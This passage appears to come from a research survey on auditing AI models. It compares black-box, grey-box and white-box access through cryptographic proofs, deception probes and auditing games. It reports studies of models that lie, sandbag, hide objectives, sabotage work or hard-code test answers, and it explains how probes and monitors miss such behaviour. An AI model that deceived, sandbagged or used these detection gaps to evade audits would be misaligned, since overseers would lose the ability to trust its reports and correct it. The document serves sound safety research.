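ARC argues that a departure from the result expected by chance must have a cause. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs instead of 50, either its structure explains the difference or the output depends on so few cases that the estimator can check them directly. This argument is plausible but far from a proof. ARC calls methods that reason from structure "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of such reasoning, so the conjecture isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute.

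The training history matters because the weights may not show how the developer chose them. Suppose a developer generates many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Sampling its outputs would reveal the high average, but nothing in the network's structure may explain it. An explanation written during the search can record that the developer chose the network for its high average.

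This is a problem for audits, because the estimator can't check the explanation it is given. That is reasonable for a developer studying its own model, which is the use ARC has in mind. An outside auditor would get the training history from the company being audited, and would have to observe the training or authenticate the record some other way. ARC considers a version with explanations that the estimator can check, but would then allow a running time longer by a factor of about the size of the model. For a model with a billion parameters, that means roughly a billion times longer, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. If the conjecture is right, the most informative audit would need both white-box access and trustworthy outside-the-box records.

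### Is the audited file the model in use?

What an auditor proves or estimates from the weights applies only to the file examined, which may not be the model that customers use. There are three main ways to check whether the service runs that file.

#### Statistical comparison

The easiest way to check whether a service runs the audited model is to compare its outputs with text generated from the audited file, using a test like the one in *Model Equality Testing*. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used that test to compare three "shadow" services, which offer well-known models through unofficial channels, with the official services. On sets of mathematics and science questions, the outputs of one shadow service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were statistically different from the official ones.

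The paper warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, partly because the test may miss occasional substitution. If a provider sends 1 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 test requests will reach it, and one unusual reply among a hundred would hardly affect the statistics. The comparison also covers only the prompts the auditor sent, which the provider might recognise.

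#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can establish that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights. The auditor, who has the weights, first calculates a *commitment*, a short string that nobody can feasibly match with different weights. The provider later attaches to an answer a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given input. A *zero-knowledge* proof doesn't reveal the weights, so customers can check it too. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer's calculation separately, and the customer checks the proofs and compares the commitment with the one for the announced model.

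The main problem is the time it takes to produce a proof. The table combines figures collected in *DiFR* (2025) with measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The numbers come from separate experiments, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce a proof |
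|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run of the model |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds per run of the model |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, for the operations it covers |
| Lightweight spot check (2026) | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds |

*DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. A transformer can process a finished text in one run, so one proof could in principle cover a whole answer. Checking a proof is much quicker than producing it, and takes 2.4 seconds for zkLLM with the smaller model.

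The lightweight method is fast because the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The customer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. A single check can miss a discrepancy elsewhere in the network, so it provides evidence about the calculation but doesn't prove all of it.

Providers are unlikely to prove every answer when each proof takes this much computation, but an auditor may not need them to. The provider could commit to each answer when giving it, then later prove a random sample chosen by the auditor. If 1 per cent of answers came from another model, 300 checks would expose this with 95 per cent probability. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about 11 hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, so their proofs would take correspondingly longer.

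Even a complete proof doesn't show that the committed model is safe or accurate, which is the purpose of the audit. It also covers only the calculation that the provider chose to prove. If the provider adds hidden instructions to the customer's request or filters the model's answer, the auditor has to include those steps in the proof or check them separately.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors support remote attestation, which lets an auditor check what software they are running. The chip calculates a digest of the program and weights as they load, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares the signed digest with the digest of the audited file. This adds little computation to each answer, because the chip runs the model as usual and nobody has to construct a mathematical proof.

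Attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. The company under audit usually controls the data centre that houses the machine, and someone with physical access may be able to extract the chip's signing key and sign false digests. Attestation covers only the machines that provide it, so the company could still send some requests to ordinary servers unless customers check every connection.

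Commitments and digests are also stricter about identity than most audits require. Rounding the weights or training the model slightly more produces a different string, even if the behaviour hardly changes. If a company updates its model every week, the auditor must either examine each version or decide in advance which changes don't need a new audit.

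## Experiments that vary access, data and computing power together

More data can make up for a lack of access to a model's internals only if it would improve the audit at least as much as that access would. The theorems don't show whether it would, because they concern the best test that each kind of access allows, while real auditors have to find their tests with limited data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured this tradeoff by simulating audits in which they varied access, data and computing power together.

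The auditor in these simulations is a *probe*, here a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer the audit's question. The levels of access run from the output, through the raw score or word probabilities, to the hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output, and none includes the weights. Data is measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. The researchers trained probes for every combination of access, data and computing power. Where a probe with little access and plenty of data does as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor could accept either combination.

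### Fairness gaps

To study fairness audits, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, some to treat two groups alike and others to treat them differently. Probes then used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3.

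Access matters little here because an auditor can estimate the gap from the outputs alone, even without a probe, as in other bias audits. Access helped somewhat when the auditor had many queries and a small probe, but the probes' design may partly explain this. A probe's input grows with the number of queries, so with 100 queries, a probe limited to 10,000 parameters had only two neurons in each layer.

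### Substituted answers

A dishonest developer might answer the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To simulate this, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers. For each query, they chose a substitute input that produced the opposite decision with about the same confidence and was otherwise as similar as possible to the query.

They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen falsified answer gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For a distinguisher that answers only 0 or 1, and answers 1 more often on falsified answers,

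$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{advantage}}{2},$$

so an advantage of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.575.

Probes given only the yes-or-no decision stayed at 0.50, regardless of their size or the amount of data. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps information that later layers lose.

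These gains depend on how well the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes for similarity alone, they lay near the classifier's decision boundary and had raw scores close to zero, so the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection.

The result for bare decisions also applies only narrowly, because the probe judged each answer separately, however many training examples it had, and each answer came from a classifier it had never seen. A real auditor could question one model at length and look for contradictions, although the theory of manipulation shows that this fails for sufficiently flexible models. An auditor with the right weights could run the model on the original query and compare the answers.

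### Lies by language models

The largest experiment used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

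| Transcripts for training | Reply text | Plus word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus five more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are average AUROCs for the largest probes. Access to one hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave better results than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Deeper layers added little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average AUROC by at most 0.035 at any level of access.

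Extra transcripts made up for the lack of hidden-layer access with Mistral, but not with Qwen. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, far below the 0.98 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. For Mistral, the larger set without hidden layers gave 0.88, slightly better than the 0.85 from the smaller set with one. If a regulator used the Mistral result to decide how many transcripts could replace hidden-layer access, an auditor of Qwen would get too little information. More varied transcripts might have helped more, since the 3,000 covered only about 300 statements, with several replies to each.

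Goyal and colleagues point out that their results are lower bounds on what each combination of resources allows, because another method might do better with the same resources. The bound for text is especially loose. The text probe received a compressed count of the words in the question and reply, which gave it little information about facts such as whether Bishkek is a city. The lies in this experiment were wrong answers to simple factual questions, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught nearly all of them from the text.

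The results with access to internals can also improve. On one hidden layer of Mistral, the best probe size averaged 0.96, while a plain logistic regression on the same uncompressed layer reached 0.99. The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the value of access, because a better method for analyzing text would shrink that difference and a better one for activations could widen it.

### Why more access can lower the score

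The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, deliberately answering a multiple-choice question wrong, and giving a false self-description.

On the multiple-choice lies, extra access sometimes made the result worse. For Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.41 with text to 0.57 with word probabilities, then fell to 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Mistral's AUROC also rose and then fell. On denials of knowledge, however, full access raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.41 to 0.68.

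In theory, a stronger auditor can ignore whatever it doesn't need. Let $\mathcal{H}_\ell$ be the set of probes possible at access level $\ell$. Each set contains the one below it, so

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\ell}} \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\ell+1}} \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where "new" refers to the new kinds of lie. The theorems about outcome indistinguishability likewise concern the best test in a class. The experiment instead measures $\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(\hat{h}_\ell)$, where $\hat{h}_\ell$ is the probe that training produced from the old kind of lie. Nothing guarantees that this number rises with $\ell$.

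Suppose one signal in a model identifies lies correctly 80 per cent of the time in every setting. Another signal responds to an instruction to deceive, so it is right 99 per cent of the time in training and half the time elsewhere. A probe with access to only the first signal will be right 80 per cent of the time on new lies. A probe with access to both will rely mainly on the second, because it is more accurate in training, and will do little better than chance on new lies.

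In the experiment, increasing the sample from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies from about 0.70 to 0.67 for probes with full access, while their score on familiar lies rose by about 0.05. The extra data seems to have taught the probes more about one kind of lie. Ordinary overfitting, in which a probe memorises accidents of a small sample, probably doesn't explain the drop, because it should diminish as the sample grows. Probes given word probabilities had less room to specialise because they received only eight summary numbers. More data still improved scores on new lies in four of the eleven combinations of model and lie type.

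Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give direct evidence that a better test can exist at the same level of access. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. A probe that read all the activations in one layer scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 directions in the same activations scored 0.929 and 0.832.

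The researchers chose those directions using labelled examples of the new deception, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind wouldn't have. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Discarding information therefore helped even without those examples, though much less on underperformance.

Detectors also learn misleading cues from the surface of the text. *Position* (2026) reports that existing deception probes often gave false positives on sarcasm and on models that were only translating or acting out a deceptive line. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests looking for one kind of deception at a time. Matching probes to kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for choosing a single probe for all kinds. However, the researchers picked the matches after seeing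 the results.

Methods that don't use activations can overfit too. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026) that their fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat prompted ones on unfamiliar cases, and that larger prompted models often did better. People can also overfit. In an experiment from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), volunteers read a model's reasoning and predicted whether its reply would be safe. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

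### Detectors that read text and detectors that read internals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes with much stronger text-based monitors, which were language models that read an AI agent's actions but not its reasoning. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then used the probes to monitor agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "yes" and "no".

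In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found the opposite in 13 models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour or belief. A language model that read the liar's written reasoning did far better at detecting lies than two activation probes. The table shows these results beside those of Chan and colleagues, who also trained a probe to predict unsafe replies. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

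| Study and target | Reads internals | Reads text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: hidden tasks, SHADE-Arena test | 0.987 | 0.977 | AUROC |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: hidden tasks, BashArena test | 0.980 | 0.976 | AUROC |
| Chan and colleagues: unsafe replies, three test sets | 0.69–0.74 | 0.52–0.65 | F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms |
| Cooney and colleagues: trained liars | 0.52 and 0.65 | 0.82 | Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies |

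The last row partly reflects how Cooney and colleagues built their test. To be sure that a model was lying, they kept only replies where its written reasoning showed the belief it was hiding. This favours a detector that reads the reasoning. Such a detector would find it harder to catch a model that kept its beliefs out of its reasoning too.

Activations also allow better detection than the weak probe scores suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these models trained to lie and one new one. With the same access as the two earlier probes, their more elaborate type of probe, trained on more varied data, had a median AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for both earlier ones.

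In the agent tests, the gap between probes and text monitors is larger at a low false-alarm rate than AUROC suggests. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless steps, their best probe for the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a leading text monitor did. This figure matters more to an auditor who has to investigate every alarm, because even a 1 per cent rate produces about 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless steps.

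A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Auditors can also use a probe like this without access to the audited model's internals. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed the records of their behaviour through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations they could read.

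Access to internals has a clearer advantage when true and false answers read the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models whether they had a particular hidden goal. Both denied it, but one denial was false. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts distinguished the two models, but a probe on their internals separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

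Even here, the auditor may not need the hidden layers. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 0.91, about the same as the probe's, and it requires only grey-box access. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) likewise found that, for most of the models it tested, output confidence identified hallucinated answers better than a probe of the activations did. An auditor with query access, unlike a detector that only reads a finished transcript, could also look for the hidden goal in the model's behaviour, for instance by checking whether it invents citations.

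All these comparisons need examples correctly labelled as lies or honest replies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief either way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a reply is wrongly labelled as a lie, the test counts a probe's correct answer as a failure.

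## Auditing games: teams with different access look for a known flaw

An auditing game avoids part of this labelling problem. The organisers plant a flaw in a model, confirm that it shows in the model's behaviour, and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The organisers then compare the auditors' answer with the planted flaw, so they don't need to decide whether the model believes anything.

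Ordinary audits don't allow this comparison, so when one finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes this uncertainty as one of two major problems with the company's own audits of new models. The other is how much of its researchers' time the audits take.

An auditing game measures how often auditors find a real flaw and, if the organisers include sound models, how often they report a flaw in a sound one. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the auditors' advantage, in much the same sense as for distinguishers. A team that flags every model has zero advantage because it flags sound models as often as flawed ones.

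### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of game for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

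This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and they relied heavily on the data. The fourth team had neither, so the comparison can't show what the weights contributed. Also, only one team failed, and even if access had made no difference, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API.

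Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. It found that the keys to winning were interpretability tools, which need the model's internals, and a tool for searching the training data by meaning. That still doesn't establish whether either would be enough alone. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel with the same access and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent, so how the search was organised also mattered a great deal.

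*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) releases a copy of the model and reports that it withstands black-box red-teaming, which is consistent with the fourth team's failure. But training data is outside-the-box information, which a company could provide without revealing any weights, and no team in the original game had the data and API access without the weights. The game's result therefore supports disclosing training data at least as strongly as it supports disclosing weights.

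### The sandbagging game

A model is sandbagging if it performs below its real ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team of three or four people to audit five models in a practice round and five harder ones in the final. In each round, two of the five models were sandbagging. The organisers could prove this because they had a password that restored those models' full performance.

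In the practice round, the auditors caught one sandbagger by reading transcripts and became moderately suspicious of the other by varying the prompts. They accused none of the sound models.

In the first phase of the final, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could query the models and read their activations, but not train them. They classified one model out of five correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three models that were not sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. Yew, one of the three that were not, was a padded copy of a small model that the auditors had as a trusted reference. They thought Yew was 95 per cent likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected it to be more capable than the reference. The scoring rules rewarded confidence, so these probabilities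 are probably exaggerated.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They identified Cedar as a sandbagger and dropped their accusation against one sound model, but they also withdrew their correct accusation against Oak, the other sandbagger. That left them right about two of the five models, whereas tossing a coin for each model would get at least three right half the time.

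The table shows how each method did on the models in the final.

| Method | Tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Blind | Found nothing suspicious about Cedar; made sound models look guilty |
| Varying the prompt | Blind | Raised Oak's score, but some sound models improved as much |
| Probes for deception | Blind | Gave high scores to Cedar; also reacted to harmless habits |
| Training on one correct demonstration | Blind, phase two | Exposed Cedar; also improved some sound models |
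| Training the model not to refuse requests | Blind, phase two | Improved no model |
| Probes for sandbagging | Afterwards | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Afterwards | Slightly larger gains where models were sandbagging, but inconsistent |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features | Afterwards | Some suspicious features, but also one in an ordinary model |

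Black-box methods missed Cedar because its wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The auditors also tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a sound one, but Cedar improved less than Yew.

The auditors also had the weights in the first phase, so it did not test black-box access alone. Their probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them. They had some reason for doubt, since the probes also reacted to double negatives, which one of the sound models used constantly.

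The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a task and see how much its score on that task rose. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but for Oak only after the game. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on the hacking exercises, the only task on which Oak was sandbagging. They had trained Oak on two other tasks, seen no effect on the hacking exercises, and concluded that it was not sandbagging. When the researchers later ran the missing test, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

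Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved after training too, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor could train a model before measuring what it can do, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. This requires permission to fine-tune and a correct demonstration of the task, which may not exist for open-ended research. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

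*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses fine-tuning to look for other hidden behaviours. The method can reveal a behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, but the auditor needs examples of similar behaviour to train on. The method's error rates are unknown.

### Tools that converse and tools that read internals

Tools are hard to compare fairly with human teams, because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor and ran it 16 times for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools. Every model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and rarely disclosed it. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them described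 the behaviour.

The agent could always chat with the model, and three further techniques prompted it in other ways. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the beginning of the model's reply. In *user sampling*, it has the model write the user's next message. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text with no conversation. "Scaffolded" versions used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the technique and returned all the results to the agent.

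| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

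The scaffolded conversational tools did best overall. Tools that read or altered internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models that were more resistant to confessing, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. The conversational tools also gave little help on the hardest group, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

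The lower scores reflect how the agent used its access, as with the probes that did worse when they had more information. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features about input and output formats in programming contests. This was a good clue, because the model was faking solutions by hard-coding the answers to test cases, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

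Internals sometimes provided the decisive clue. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and scaffolded prefilling raised it to 15.

These results compare finished tools more than kinds of access. The three conversational techniques added nothing without the second model writing prompts, and similar help might improve tools that use internals. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, and a better investigator might follow up clues that it missed. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was correct, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

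*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared tools without running a full investigation. The models tested had information, such as a secret word or the user's sex, that they denied having. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from a transcript and the output of one tool. When the questions asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. In the third, the secret word, no tool worked well alone.

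Tools that read the model's internals also helped, but less. A model that refuses to answer may not need to recall the secret, in which case its activations contain nothing for the tool to find. The internal tools gave the guesser useful information more often when the conversation gave the model a reason to use the secret, such as a question whose answer depended on the user's sex.

Both papers use "black-box" broadly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that interfaces don't normally let an auditor sample from a half-written user message. An auditor with an ordinary chat window might therefore be unable to use the most successful conversational tools. A company could provide these tools without revealing activations or weights, so they would be a small concession for a company reluctant to give more access.

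### Games with queries alone

Queries can be enough when a model doesn't try to hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models that sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two that didn't. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversation transcripts. A researcher who has the same role in the company's real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and he classified all five correctly.

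The agent's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs without deeper access, by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

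Queries also work well on small models that predict a number. In Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, the language model GPT-6 Astra audited networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. It could either see a network's weights or only query its predictions. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with queries as with weights. When it had the weights but no tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. This agrees with the theory of code access, in which weights are of little use to an auditor who can't compute with them.

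A second game used real data from a stroke trial and closely resembles the medical board's audit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left 8 others unchanged. Some flawed models underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had an abrupt jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only queries, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws and missing the smallest reversal.

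The flaws were large. In the underestimated subgroups, for example, a risk that should have been 50 per cent came out as 27 per cent. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written to search for those three kinds found all 24, so the game doesn't show how the language model would perform on an unexpected flaw.

The false reports are a bigger concern for anyone who wants to certify that a model is sound. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. On the models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. However, the auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

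### What a win or a loss establishes

A win shows that the team's access was enough to find a particular flaw. A loss is harder to interpret, because a team's result, like the probe scores of Goyal and colleagues, is only a lower bound on what its access allows. In the sandbagging game, the auditors failed twice despite having enough access to succeed. They could have accused Cedar in phase one based on their probes, and they could have exposed Oak in phase two with one more training run.

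A theorem can cover even tests that nobody has thought of yet. Dwork and colleagues prove that some small model passes every records test of a given size, and other proofs show that certain planted flaws escape any efficient examination of the weights. No number of failed teams in an auditing game could prove that a flaw is undetectable at some level of access. But these theorems establish only that such models exist. They don't predict whether auditors will find a hidden objective in some other model, and they would still hold if auditors found one.

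Even estimating one team's success rate reliably takes more games than people can easily play. By the rule of three, a team would have to find about 60 different flaws without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than one in twenty flaws of that kind. Taylor and colleagues had one team and ten models, and say they can offer no statistical guarantees. AI agents can play more games, but repeated runs on the same model add less information than new flaws do.

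All of these estimates apply to planted flaws, which are not a random sample of natural ones. Planted flaws could be easier to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave a small, readable trace inside the model. Cywiński and colleagues had to correct an early version of their experiment in which such traces made white-box tools look unrealistically effective. Planted flaws could also be harder to find than accidental ones, since Taylor's organisers were trying to defeat the auditors.

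Some researchers have studied behaviours that nobody planted. CHIVE, a system from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of those edits no better than agents that just read the transcript. This result concerns explaining behaviour that CHIVE had already found, not how much natural misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Measuring that would require a complete list of a model's natural flaws to compare with the auditors' findings.

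## Real audits and the access they had

Auditors of a working system have no list of planted flaws to check their findings against, and they rarely choose what access they get. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments of leading AI companies relied on public information and products anyone could use. Companies that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms few outsiders saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

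### Scores and outcomes: COMPAS

The best-known audit of past records concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For *Machine Bias* (2016), reporters at the news organisation ProPublica got the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They then searched criminal records to see who faced new charges within two years. They could not run the tool, so they had what the theory calls sample access.

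| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Among those with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

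Both sets of figures come from the same table, and both are correct. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they are connected. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders with a low score, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score. Then

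$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

In these records, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the tool's positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants had equalled those for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. Deeper access to COMPAS could not have settled this part of the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which standard a fair tool should meet. Outcome indistinguishability is closer to Northpointe's standard. Even a predictor that gave every defendant's true probability of reoffending could produce unequal false positive rates.

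The records also left open how COMPAS calculated its scores. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar past and later offences. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker objected in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this calculation assumed too simple a relationship between age and the score. They could not fully reconstruct the score because it could draw on up to 137 answers, few of which were in the records. Someone able to run COMPAS could have varied one answer at a time and seen how the score changed.

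ProPublica also made an error in assembling the records that affected some of its results. Matias Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied the two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. It also lowers the PPV figures Northpointe relied on, but hardly changes the false positive rates. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

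### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor examine the tools every year and to publish a summary. The auditor normally works from records of the tool's past use. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8.

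Records are enough for this calculation because it requires only averages within known groups. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so the audit can't pass or fail a tool. It also doesn't cover age or disability, and it can't show whether the people selected became good employees. The rules let an auditor combine several employers' records, and the published ratio may then not match the ratio at any one of them.

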